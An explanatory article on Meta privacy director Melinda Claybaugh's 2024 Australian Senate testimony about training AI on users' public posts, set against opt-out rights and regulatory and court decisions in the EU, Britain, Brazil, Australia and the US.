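# Melinda Claybaugh on privacy law, consent and the use of personal data to train AI

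## Who Melinda Claybaugh is, and the privacy law at issue

Melinda Claybaugh is a director of privacy policy at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In September 2024 she told Australian legislators that Meta trains its AI partly on users' public posts, as GZERO Media reported in *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*. Privacy laws in some countries let a company train AI on people's posts only if it has a recognised justification, and give people a right to object. Users in other countries may have no right to object.

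Before joining Meta, Claybaugh spent twelve years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and polices competition. According to the International Institute of Communications profile *Melinda Claybaugh*, she first worked on consumer privacy and data security enforcement in the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection. She later moved to the Office of International Affairs, where she represented the United States in discussions at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and in APEC, a forum of economies around the Pacific. Her work there included helping to design international privacy frameworks and getting data protection authorities, the regulators that enforce privacy law, to cooperate across borders. An undated FTC notice about a San Francisco meeting of Asia-Pacific privacy authorities lists her as the staff contact.

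During her years at the FTC, Claybaugh worked in a legal tradition that differs from Europe's. The agency brings privacy cases largely under a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so a typical case depends on whether a company misled or harmed its customers. European law requires a company to have a lawful reason before it uses personal data at all.

Her team at Meta advocates on specific legislative proposals to advance what the International Institute of Communications describes as the company's vision of "globally-consistent privacy laws that protect people's data while enabling innovation". It also helps design policy for new or complicated problems. The stated aim doesn't specify how strict those laws should be. They could be consistent whether everyone had the European right to object or no one did.

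Her title has stayed much the same. Digital Watch listed her as director of privacy policy in its record of *Main Session 2* at a 2025 internet governance forum in Norway. The Privacy Security Academy listed her as "Privacy Policy Director, Meta" for a May 2026 panel on wearable devices and health AI, in *Melinda Claybaugh, Jordan Wrigley, Lynn Parker Dupree, Nils Tracy*. GZERO Media called her "global privacy director", which suggests a more senior post than the one she holds. Erin Egan, Meta's Chief Privacy Officer for policy, leads the global privacy and data policy team, according to the company's profile *Erin Egan*.

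Claybaugh has said little in public about AI training. Her statements come from one Australian parliamentary hearing and a handful of panels. Meta has made most of the detailed legal case in announcements and policies that do not carry her name. She testified on Meta's behalf, so her testimony gives the company's position, which she may or may not share.

### How a post becomes training data

If a woman in Lyon posts a captioned photo of her dog on Instagram and sets the audience to everyone, Meta calls the photo and caption public content, a term that also covers posts and comments with the same audience. They are also first-party data, because Meta holds them through her use of its service and doesn't need to copy them from another website.

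Meta can then add the post to a dataset, a large collection of examples. On its transparency site, Meta says its datasets include publicly available data, licensed data, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, people's exchanges with its AI features, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. The company cleans this material by removing duplicates and low-quality items and stripping identifying details from some of the data. It sometimes adds labels for things like topic or sentiment. Cleaning does not remove all personal information, and Meta acknowledges that the datasets may include names and other details that people have shared publicly.

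Software then splits the material into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, a small piece of a picture, or a few milliseconds of video. Meta says each model is usually trained on trillions of tokens. At this stage, the model is an enormous set of adjustable numbers. For text, the training software gives the model a sequence of tokens, has it predict the next one, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the prediction would have been closer to the real text. It repeats this across the whole dataset.

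Leaving the Biscuit post out before this process starts is easy, because Meta needs only a list of accounts to skip. Afterwards, there is no entry for an engineer to find and delete, because the caption, like every other post, has slightly changed a great many numbers in the model. A post's effect is not always negligible, since a model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data. The straightforward remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the post, which is very expensive for a large model. If the company has already released the model for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, retraining doesn't change the copies on other people's machines.

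This is why it matters when a person opts out. The Icelandic government, in a notice on its public portal Island.is, told users to object before the end of May 2025, because their content could otherwise already be part of training data "that cannot be removed again". Meta (2024), in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, promised that an objection made before training began would keep a person's data out of that round and later ones. In its objection form, a copy of which a user posted online, Meta also promises to leave the person's information out of "future development and improvement" of its models. Neither promise covers models that Meta has already trained. But Meta continually adds new data and trains new models, so a late objection can still help keep a person's information out of later ones.

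### Consent, legitimate interests and the right to object

The most relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including information that the person has made public. The woman in Lyon let anyone see her photo, but Meta still needs a justification for each use it makes of it.

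The GDPR's term for that justification is a legal basis, and Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. The argument over AI training is about consent and legitimate interests.

Consent is agreement that a person gives before the use of their data begins, and it is what people usually mean by opt-in. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Ignoring a notice does not count as consent, because silence is ambiguous.

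Legitimate interests allow a company to go ahead without asking, provided that it passes three tests. Torraco and Brogi (2025), in *The Illusion of Choice*, a conference presentation on Meta's AI training, set them out in order:

1. The company must have a lawful interest. Building a commercial AI product can be one.
2. The use must be necessary for that interest. If Meta could build an equally good model from licensed or anonymous text, it would have trouble here.
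3. The people's rights and freedoms must not outweigh the interest. What they could reasonably have expected matters, and somebody who posted a holiday photo in 2010 was hardly thinking of generative AI.

The third test leaves the most room for disagreement because a regulator or judge must weigh unlike things against each other. Torraco and Brogi argue that Meta's users had no reasonable expectation of this use. They also cite a separate GDPR rule, purpose limitation, which requires a company that collected data for one purpose to check that a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

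A company that relies on legitimate interests must also respect the right to object, or opt out, in Article 21. A person can tell the company to stop using their data in this way, but the company may continue if it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Meta has not used this exception in Europe and says it honours every objection.

Opt-in and opt-out both let people decide, but their results differ greatly when most people do nothing. If only 40 of 1,000 adults with public accounts ever respond to a notice about AI training, Meta may use the posts of at most 40 people under opt-in and at least 960 under opt-out, however those 40 respond. The rule alone decides what happens to the posts of the other 960. Some of them would have been glad to help, and others would have objected had they seen or understood the notice. According to the Icelandic notice on Island.is,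 processing is "deemed approved" without an objection. That is a fair account of the practical effect but loose as law, because under legitimate interests nobody has approved the processing and the company does not need them to.

A reasonable argument for the larger number is that Meta's models need varied data to learn dialects, local knowledge and how different countries use humour and sarcasm, as the company explained in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). Forty volunteers would probably be a poor sample of any of that. But Torraco and Brogi argue that people are not equally able to use the right to object in practice, which they connect to differences in literacy, resources and access to procedures. The people who stay in the data by default may therefore partly be those least able to get out.

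In countries without such a right, a user can only restrict who can see a post, delete it, or leave the service.

### What Meta trains on

Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on December 16 of that year, has a separate entry for developing and improving the company's AI. The entry lists public content that "you or others create or share", such as posts, comments and audio, along with people's interactions with Meta's AI features and information from partners, vendors and other third parties. A further revision took effect on July 23, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of changes to company terms. The wording on public content and AI interactions barely changed, judging by the copy in Too Long Didn't Read's *Privacy Policy* (2026). Meta's descriptions of individual models are consistent with the policy. In July 2026, Meta (2026) named publicly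 shared Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data for its model Muse Spark, and Meta (2026) did the same for Muse Image.

Both main categories cover more than their names suggest. According to Meta documentation quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, names, usernames and profile pictures are always public, as are activity in public groups and comments on other people's public content. So someone who shares every post with friends only still produces public content by commenting on a newspaper's page. Interactions with Meta's AI include more than the questions people type. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, also counted the responses users receive, the actions they request, the feedback they give and what other people tell the AI about them.

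As for what stays out, Meta has given three main assurances, and each has a limit.

The first concerns posts with a restricted audience. In 2024 mttaggart, a contributor to a site that rates terms of service, copied a passage from Meta's Privacy Center into *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*. In it, Meta said it does not train on posts or comments "with an audience other than Public". That assurance does not cover the always-public items.

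The second exclusion is private messages. Meta says it does not train on messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI features. The company amended this statement in March 2026 to make clear that it may train on messages shared this way. The exception is significant because the person who shares a message may not be the person who wrote it.

The third is age. Meta says that it does not train on public data from the accounts of people under 18 in the European Union. It said this when it resumed training there, after what Fortune (2025) described as a halt following activists' privacy concerns. Meta's transparency site, which covers its products worldwide, lists the same sources without limiting them to adults, so the European assurance can't be assumed to apply elsewhere.

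An objection applies to a person's account, but people also appear in each other's posts. In the copied objection form, Meta warns that it may still process information about someone who has objected, for example if they appear in an image that another user shares publicly or are mentioned in a public caption. PolitiFact noted in a November 2025 check of claims about Meta's AI that the same is true of people who have never joined. A man with no Facebook account can enter the training data through a friend's wedding photos, and he has no audience setting to prevent this.

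## The Australian Senate hearing of September 2024

In March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence to study the technology's benefits and risks. Claybaugh gave evidence alongside Simon Milner, Meta's vice-president for public policy in the Asia-Pacific, at the last of the committee's six public hearings, in Canberra on September 11. The chair, Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party, and his deputy, David Shoebridge of the Greens, questioned them about training data.

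Meta had already said in 2023 that it was training generative AI on publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts. In June 2024, the magazine Information Age reported in *Meta already using Australian Facebook Instagram posts to train* that these included Australians' posts, while some local media thought Meta had not yet started.

### What Claybaugh told the senators

Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australian posts from as far back as 2007 for its AI products. Claybaugh answered, "We have not done that," according to *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024). Shoebridge then said that Meta had decided to take the photos and text from every public post since 2007, unless people had deliberately set their posts to private, and asked if that was the reality. "Correct," Claybaugh replied.

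Lazzaro (2024), in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to*, describes this as a denial followed by an admission under pressure. More charitably, Claybaugh may have been rejecting the breadth of Sheldon's question. Evans describes the claim she first rejected as being about the data of all Australians, and the version she accepted covered only public posts. She also told Sheldon that "we are using public data to train our foundation model", as quoted in *Tech Giant's Bombshell Admission*. Even so, her first answer was misleading, because Meta had used posts from 2007.

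Claybaugh said that Meta did not train on data from the accounts of people under 18. Sheldon asked about public photos of his own children on his account, and she acknowledged that Meta would use them. The exclusion depends on the account holder's age, so it does not cover children in public photos that adults post.

She could not say what happened to posts that today's adults made as minors. Someone who joined Facebook at 14 in 2010 would have been 28 in 2024. If Meta checked only her current age, it could have trained on four years of public posts she made before turning 18. Sheldon sent Meta further questions in writing on September 27, and the company replied on October 24. It neither confirmed nor denied using such photos, according to the Australian Senate committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee also complained that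 Meta had not answered the question about children's photos on adults' accounts. Meta's written reply did not answer it, but Claybaugh had done so at the hearing.

The senators also asked how anyone in 2007 could have knowingly consented to their data being used to train AI that would not exist for more than a decade. "I can't speak to what people did or did not know," Claybaugh said. Meta did not answer a written follow-up question on this point.

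Meta described the training in its privacy policy, which ran to 20,000 words and would take about 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Meta's representatives accepted that users weren't reading it, as Brookes reported in *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*. Milner, not Claybaugh, defended the company on this point. He admitted that the policy was onerous but said that "compulsory opt-in at all times" would annoy most people, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*. That is a fair objection to constant requests for permission, but not to an opt-out form, which people can ignore if they don't mind the training.

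### Two errors in the coverage

Muscat (2024), in *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data*, mistakenly wrote that Meta had been feeding posts into its AI models since 2007, which is the date of the oldest posts. Meta launched Llama, its family of large language models, in 2023. Claybaugh may have added to the confusion by telling the committee that AI had been fundamental to Meta's products since Facebook introduced its news feed in 2006. The software that chooses posts for a news feed is a different kind of AI from the models the senators were asking about.

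The other error is describing Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts as "scraping", which usually means using automated software to copy data from other people's websites. Those posts are first-party data, collected through Meta's own services. Meta does also train on material from the wider web, and it told the committee that site owners could block such collection with robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated crawlers. Claybaugh said "Correct" to a question that used the word "scrape", but a week later Meta objected to the term because the posts were first-party data, according to InnovationAus' *Meta dismisses AI scraping concerns as semantics*. Although the distinction doesn't make the use any less surprising to someone who posted a photo, it affects which part of Australian privacy law applies.

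### "Public data"

Claybaugh's first defence was that the posts were public, and that users who disliked the training could change the audience setting. This defence has some merit, because anyone can look at a public post, and a user who switches to friends-only keeps most of their future posts out of Meta's training data.

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the American privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies wrongly treat publicly available data as free to take, although privacy law regularly protects it. They say principles such as consent and limits on new uses still matter when other people can already see the information. Because they are writing about scraping, not all of their objections apply to a company that uses its own users' posts, but their main point does. Someone who lets strangers see a holiday photo hasn't thereby agreed to let a company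 use it to build a commercial product.

The audience setting is also a poor substitute for an opt-out. A café owner in Hobart who posts her lunch menu on Instagram needs strangers to see it. In Europe she could object to AI training and keep her public audience, but in Australia she could avoid training only by giving up that audience. Claybaugh also told the committee that making an account private would not undo past use, according to Lazzaro.

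Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Brookes that website owners were happy to let search engines copy their pages because they got exposure in return. But she said it wasn't clear what Australians had gained from Meta's training.

Claybaugh answered that large amounts of data make AI tools more flexible and powerful and help avoid bias. She also said that Meta filtered out personal information, although the company acknowledges that some remains. Meta later made a similar case to the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, saying that its models needed local data to represent "Australian concepts", as quoted in GadgetGuy's *Meta explains why it needs to train its AI on Australian data*. This is a good reason to want posts from many Australians, but a weaker reason to refuse an opt-out, unless so many people would use it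 that the remaining posts would no longer be representative. Meta accepted that risk in Europe, where it offered an opt-out.

### "A very specific legal framework"

Claybaugh's second argument was that Europeans had an opt-out that Australians lacked because Meta was responding to "a very specific legal framework" in Europe, as quoted in Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI*. She could not say what might happen in Australia later, but she said Meta would comply if Australian lawmakers adopted Europe's privacy controls. A Meta spokesperson similarly told Lazzaro that people could object depending on where they lived, "consistent with local privacy laws".

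At the time of the hearing, Meta was training AI on Australians' posts and gave them no way to object. Europeans could object, even though Meta had paused training on their posts that June.

Claybaugh's explanation describes Meta's behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why Meta couldn't voluntarily offer Australians the same form. X, formerly Twitter, had let users in every country opt out of AI training since July 2024, according to TechRadar's *Australian Facebook and Instagram posts are feeding Meta's AI machine*. So a large platform could offer an opt-out without waiting for each country to require one. Of the reasons Claybaugh gave the committee, only Meta's need for a lot of data would explain why it didn't.

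### What Australian law required

Claybaugh was right that no Australian law required an opt-out form. The Privacy Act 1988 contains no general right to object, although a government review proposed one in 2023. But that doesn't mean the Act allowed Meta to train on the posts without asking.

The Act rests on thirteen Australian Privacy Principles. Principle 3 covers the collection of personal information, including by scraping, and requires lawful and fair means. Principle 6 covers new uses of information that an organisation already holds, which is the case with Meta's first-party data. Under Principle 6, an organisation that collected information for one purpose can use it for another if the person consents. Without consent, and unless some other exception applies, it has to meet two conditions:

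1. The person would reasonably expect the new use.
2. The new use is related to the original purpose. If the information is sensitive, for example because it reveals someone's health, religion or ethnic origin, the new use must be directly related.

Forty days after the hearing, the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explained how these rules apply to AI. It released its advice on October 21, 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*. In its *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*, the OAIC warns developers not to assume that they may use data simply because it is public. What people expected when a company collected their information is especially important, and the OAIC says that in many cases the company will find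 it difficult to show that people reasonably expected their information to be used to train generative AI.

In its list of main points, the OAIC advises that a company that cannot show this should seek consent "and/or" offer a meaningful opt-out, but further down it writes "and". The difference matters a lot to Meta, since a simple objection form might be enough under the first wording. Amending the privacy policy probably would not be enough. *OAIC draws lines on data usage for generative AI training*, published by iTnews, says that changing privacy terms or notifying customers is unlikely to establish consent for data a company already holds.

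Meta would find it hard to justify training AI on a public photo from 2009 of a family outside their mosque. The photo may well count as sensitive information, the family could hardly have expected generative AI, and training a model is not obviously related to showing friends a picture, let alone directly related. Meta's case is stronger for a post from late 2024, when the practice had been in the news. It could also argue that it has always collected posts partly to improve its products, and that AI is now one of them. The guidance is the regulator's view of the law, not a ruling against Meta, and a court might read Principle 6 more generously. Still, the guidance makes Claybaugh's contrast with Europe look too simple, because Australian law limited new uses of old data even though Australians had no personal right to object.

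### Britain, Brazil and the United States

Meta had planned to start training on British and EU users' public posts on June 26, 2024, and offered them a form to object in advance. The Irish and British regulators both asked for more time, as RMIT noted in *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials*, and Meta paused in both places. Britain had kept the GDPR's rules, including the right to object, in its own law after leaving the EU.

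On September 13, two days after Claybaugh testified, Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training in Britain. It said it would use only adults' public content, notify people in its apps, honour earlier objections and provide a simpler objection form. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, noted that Meta had made objecting easier and allowed more time for it, but did not welcome the plan or its legal basis and stressed that it had not approved the training.

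Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, went further. On July 2, 2024, it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data or be fined 50,000 reais a day. It objected to Meta's legal basis for using the data, its unclear explanations, the obstacles to opting out and the lack of safeguards for children. GZERO Media mentioned the order in its September report on Claybaugh's testimony, but the ANPD had already lifted it on August 30, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The plan required Meta to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify its objection form and exclude data from the accounts of under-18s.

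Americans were in much the same position as Australians. Evans wrote that Meta had offered US users an opt-out, but this appears to be a mistake. According to TechYes' *Meta training ai models facebook instagram photo post data*, people outside Europe and Brazil could not opt out while keeping their posts public. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy statute, one of the strongest in the country, largely excludes information that people have made available to the general public.

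| Place | Right to object in law | Regulator's action in 2024 | Meta's offer in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Irish authority asked for a delay | Objection form, with training on hold |
| Britain | Yes | Asked for a delay, then monitored | Simpler form and in-app notices |
| Brazil | Yes, but narrower | Ordered a halt, then lifted it on conditions | Simpler form, emails and in-app notices |
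| Australia | No general right | Sought a meeting, then published guidance | Audience settings only |
| United States | No general federal right | No comparable intervention | Audience settings only |

This pattern mostly supports Claybaugh's account. Meta offered an objection form in places where the law gave people a right to object, and did so in the EU and Britain before the regulators asked it to wait. The regulators changed the timing and quality of the offer. British and Brazilian users got clearer notices and an easier form because officials pressed for them.

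Brazil is harder to classify. The Brazilian right, as worded, covers only uses that break the law, so the threat of daily fines may have mattered more there than the right itself. All three places with an opt-out had both a statute and an active regulator, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

### The committee's findings and what followed

In its final report in November 2024, the Australian Senate committee criticised a "glaring absence of transparency" among developers such as Meta, Google and Amazon. It said these developers had evaded questions about personal information and about data from their own users. Meta had confirmed in writing that it trained on public posts dating back to 2007, but had not answered questions about Messenger and WhatsApp.

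The committee itself made a mistake about opt-outs. It wrote that the three companies trained on user data on an opt-out basis, except for some Google services, and that users would have to read the privacy policies to learn of this right. Australians on Facebook and Instagram had no right to opt out, as Claybaugh had told the committee.

None of the committee's thirteen recommendations called for a right to object to AI training. Its main proposal was a new law on high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models, with stricter requirements for testing, transparency and accountability. The committee also wanted developers to license and pay for the copyrighted work of artists and writers. A parent whose family photos had gone into the same datasets would have benefited only indirectly, through the transparency rules. In their *Dissenting report*, James McGrath and Linda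 Reynolds, senators from the opposition Coalition, argued that AI policy should protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the technology's economic opportunities.

The government did not follow the main recommendation. By December 2025 it had abandoned mandatory rules for high-risk AI and turned to strengthening existing laws, according to White & Case's *Year in Review* (2025).

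Privacy reform moved slowly too. In late 2024, Parliament passed a first set of amendments that did not include a right to object. From December 10, 2026, they require privacy policies to disclose automated decisions that may significantly affect people, a separate matter from AI training. In a briefing from around the end of 2025, the OAIC still listed the second set of amendments as a future reform. In the OAIC's *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business*, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind had called for a duty to handle personal information in a "fair and reasonable" way. Such a duty could apply to AI training even without a right to object.

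In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Harnessing data and digital technology inquiry* (2025), Meta asked Australia to keep the Privacy Act's basic design and flexible principles. The submission does not present this argument as Claybaugh's. Meta also warned that recent developments were putting the country "out of step with international norms". That is a weak argument against a right to object, which would bring Australia closer to the EU and Britain.

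The July 2026 version of Meta's privacy policy does not make clear whether Australians can now object to the use of their data to train AI, because Meta has offered its objection forms country by country.

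## Meta's pause and return in the European Union

When Claybaugh told Australian senators that Europeans could opt out because of a "very specific legal framework", European regulators had not yet agreed on what that framework required. Meta wanted to rely on legitimate interests and let people object, while its critics said it had to get consent first. Meta made its case through announcements and lawyers rather than through Claybaugh.

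### How Meta stopped and started again

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train a large language model on adults' public content. By early June Meta was notifying millions of Europeans of a new privacy policy that would take effect on June 26.

On June 6, noyb, a Vienna privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to data protection authorities in eleven countries. noyb (2024) asked them for an urgent temporary ban, which Article 66 of the GDPR lets national authorities impose without waiting for the lead regulator. It argued that the new policy would let Meta use nearly everything it had collected since 2007, public or not, for an "AI technology" that the policy did not define. Meta had described a much narrower plan to the DPC, so noyb was partly attacking loose drafting, but users saw the policy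 and not Meta's letters to the DPC.

The DPC also had concerns, and Meta paused the plan that month after hearing them. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common interpretations, for a formal opinion. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on December 17. The opinion gave regulators general criteria for judging AI training and did not rule on Meta's plan.

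On April 14, 2025, Meta announced that it would start training on May 27. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent the company a warning letter on April 30 and asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training on May 12. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on May 14. In its announcement, copied in *NOYB sends Meta a cease and desist letter over Ai optimization*, noyb complained that some regulators were acting largely as Meta's messenger by urging people to opt out.

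On May 21, 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *DPC statement on Meta AI*, which listed improvements that Meta had made and required a report, expected in October, on how well the safeguards were working. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, read the statement as implying that the DPC did not object. That reading is reasonable, although the DPC did not call the training lawful.

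Hamburg's regulator disagreed and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), opened urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months. But the Cologne court ruled for Meta on May 23, and the regulator dropped its case on May 27, the day the training was due to begin.

### Whether Meta needed the posts

Meta had little trouble showing a lawful interest. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, Meta wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft text, adapted to regional customs. The court held that commercial interests count, and the EDPB had already accepted in its opinion that AI training could serve a legitimate interest. In 2024 noyb had objected that "AI technology" could mean anything from a chatbot to a killer drone. That was a good objection to the 2024 policy,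 but it was much weaker against the product Meta described in 2025.

Necessity was harder to show, because Meta had to prove that no less intrusive method would work as well. In June 2024 it said it needed Europeans' public posts to reflect their "languages, geography and cultural references", as quoted in ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*.

The consumer association replied that Meta could use synthetic or anonymised data, or only people's conversations with its AI. The EDPB had told regulators to consider such alternatives. The association also argued that Meta had to show why it needed each item of data. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, similarly told Meta that it had not shown that the training was necessary.

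The court rejected the item-by-item standard. It reasoned that if legitimate interests can justify AI training in principle, judges must not set conditions nobody could meet. It found no sufficiently reliable alternative and gave Meta credit for removing some identifying details. Scraping the web instead would have been more intrusive, because people would have lost the protections Meta offered its own users.

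The court was right about individual items, since no developer could show that a language model needs one particular caption. A better question is why Meta needed the posts of everyone who didn't object. noyb put the number of European users at about 400 million. If one in ten agreed to the training, Meta would have the public posts of about 40 million people. Those people might still be unrepresentative, but Meta could test whether the resulting model would be noticeably worse. The Cologne court was poorly placed to find out, because it held its hearing the day before it ruled, and in urgent proceedings Meta only had to show that its account was more likely true than not.

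### Old posts and the ruling on advertising

The remaining test weighs the company's interest against people's rights. noyb's main precedent was a July 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, case C-252/21. The Court held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising with users' data, partly because users could not reasonably expect this without giving consent. It also doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' rights. noyb argued that if Meta's interest in advertising did not outweigh those rights, its interest in a vaguer and broader use of the data could not either.

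This is a serious argument, but the advertising case was about detailed profiles of individuals, which Meta built partly by tracking them on other websites and apps. Training AI on public posts doesn't aim to profile anyone, and strangers could already read the posts. The Cologne judges took their legitimate interests test from the 2023 judgment and still reached the opposite result.

The judges did agree with noyb about what users could have expected. The EDPB had advised considering whether the data were public, how the person and the company were connected, where the data came from and what privacy settings the service offered. On this basis, the court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only on posts made from June 26, 2024 onwards, because Meta had announced on June 10 that training would start on that date. The judges refused to infer an earlier expectation from other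 companies' practice of scraping the web, since even a widespread practice may be abusive.

When Meta began training in May 2025, the expected posts covered eleven months, and the unexpected ones went back as far as 2007. The court allowed Meta to use both. It reasoned that the harm was limited because anyone could already see the posts and find them through search engines. It also considered the risks that a model might reproduce personal details and that Meta could not fully delete them later. According to Mondaq, the court also noted that Meta had announced its plan in 2024, had told users they could object, and would not begin before the end of May 2025.

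In effect, the court let advance notice make up for the fact that people did not expect their posts to be used to train AI when they wrote them. This is reasonable for someone who received the notice and understood it. noyb had also worried about dormant accounts, whose owners would probably miss a notice in the app, but the court described the data as coming from active accounts. The reasoning is weakest for people who appear in other users' posts, because many of them had no account through which Meta could notify them.

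### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data revealing sensitive details such as health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. According to noyb, Meta has said that it cannot separate such data from the rest. This could make the training unlawful, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a single sensitive item can bring a whole batch of data under the ban if the company collects the batch together and cannot separate the items.

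One exception to the ban on processing sensitive data covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It applies to a woman's public post about her own cancer treatment, but not to her brother's post about it. For sensitive data about other people, the Cologne court interpreted the ban narrowly. It drew on EU case law about search engines, which do not have to check every page for sensitive material in advance but must respond when the person concerned asks.

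The comparison with search engines is strained because a search engine can remove a link within days, while Meta cannot simply remove a post from a trained model. The EDPB's opinion did not help either, because it did not address Article 9. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the court's decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

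The consumer association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The court held that combining data means linking one person's data from both services, which Meta was not doing. It acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree.

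### The objection form

In 2024, noyb called Meta's objection form "a farce". Users had to log in to see it and give personal reasons for objecting, when Meta could have let them opt out with a single click, as they would unsubscribe from a newsletter.

According to the DPC, by May 2025 the form was easier to use, worked inside the apps and was available across Europe. Meta had notified all users in both years and kept the form open for more than a year in total. It also gave people more time and explained how to make all their published posts private at once. The consumer association told the court about users who had technical problems, but the judges considered these isolated cases. They looked at a screenshot of the form and found it uncomplicated for an average user.

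The form therefore improved a lot, but Meta could still use people's posts without hearing from them. The judges acknowledged that objecting still did not protect people who appear in other users' posts, and that schools, kindergartens, companies and fan pages could not object at all. A parent whose child appears on a kindergarten's public page depends on the kindergarten to restrict or remove the photo.

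Suppose Marta, an adult in Kraków, posted a public photo in 2012 of herself and her friend Piotr at a political rally. Piotr has never had a Facebook account.

Marta can object to Meta's use of the public content on her account, including this photo. To keep it out of the first round of training, she had to object by May 26, 2025, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). She can still object, but that would only affect later training. She could also restrict the photo to friends or delete it. None of these steps would cover a copy that someone else had posted publicly.

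Piotr also has a right to object, because the GDPR protects anyone whose data a company uses, and that right does not expire. But Marta's form helps him only if she uses it. Meta's notices went to account holders, and Piotr may not know that the photo exists. If he does, he can write to ask Meta not to use his image. The photo may reveal his political opinions, but under the Cologne court's approach the ban on using sensitive data would help him only after he asked, and by then Meta may already have trained a model on the photo.

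### Why consent would not solve everything

noyb's remedy is opt-in consent. This would have kept Marta's photo out of the training unless she agreed, but it would not have given Piotr a say either. If Marta had clicked "yes", she would have been agreeing to the use of his face as well as her own.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, the American scholars who reject the idea that public data are free to take, also object more broadly to relying on individual choice. Their 2024 essay *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* argues that people who are given control over their data will often give up that control, even without manipulative design. They want the law to limit what companies can do with data instead of making each person responsible for managing their own.

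Their criticism applies to both Meta's opt-out and noyb's opt-in. The Cologne judges conceded that average users could hardly assess the technical questions behind their decision, but said that anyone in doubt could object. A consent box would leave these users no better informed, and many would probably click "agree" to continue using the service.

Opt-in would still be better for people who ignore the question, because Meta could not use their posts. But Piotr would benefit more from rules that work without anyone's choice, such as a duty to blur or exclude the faces of people who have no account. Some of the safeguards the DPC listed in 2025 work this way. Meta removes identifying details and filters both its datasets and its models' output.

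### Later rulings and supervision

The Cologne decision is final on the urgent application, but it rests on a summary examination and does not bind other courts. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application against Meta, from a Dutch foundation, because the foundation had waited too long. That decision therefore adds little on whether the training is lawful. Only the Court of Justice could settle that question for the whole EU.

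The DPC has continued to negotiate safeguards with companies and then ask for evidence that the safeguards work. It required a similar report from LinkedIn within five months of the start of training (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*). In April 2026 one of its commissioners said that the DPC could review whether AI companies were correctly weighing their interests against people's rights (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). The DPC can therefore still find fault with Meta's training, but a finding years later would do little for people whose posts had already been used to train a model.

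### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR. The article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

Member states changed their minds more than once about the proposed article on legitimate interest. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the idea in February 2026, provided it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026), but the member states rejected the article in a draft in April. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that wording to the same effect returned in a draft of May 21. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described a compromise that had removed the legal basis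 again and left much of the reform to explanatory passages and EDPB guidance.

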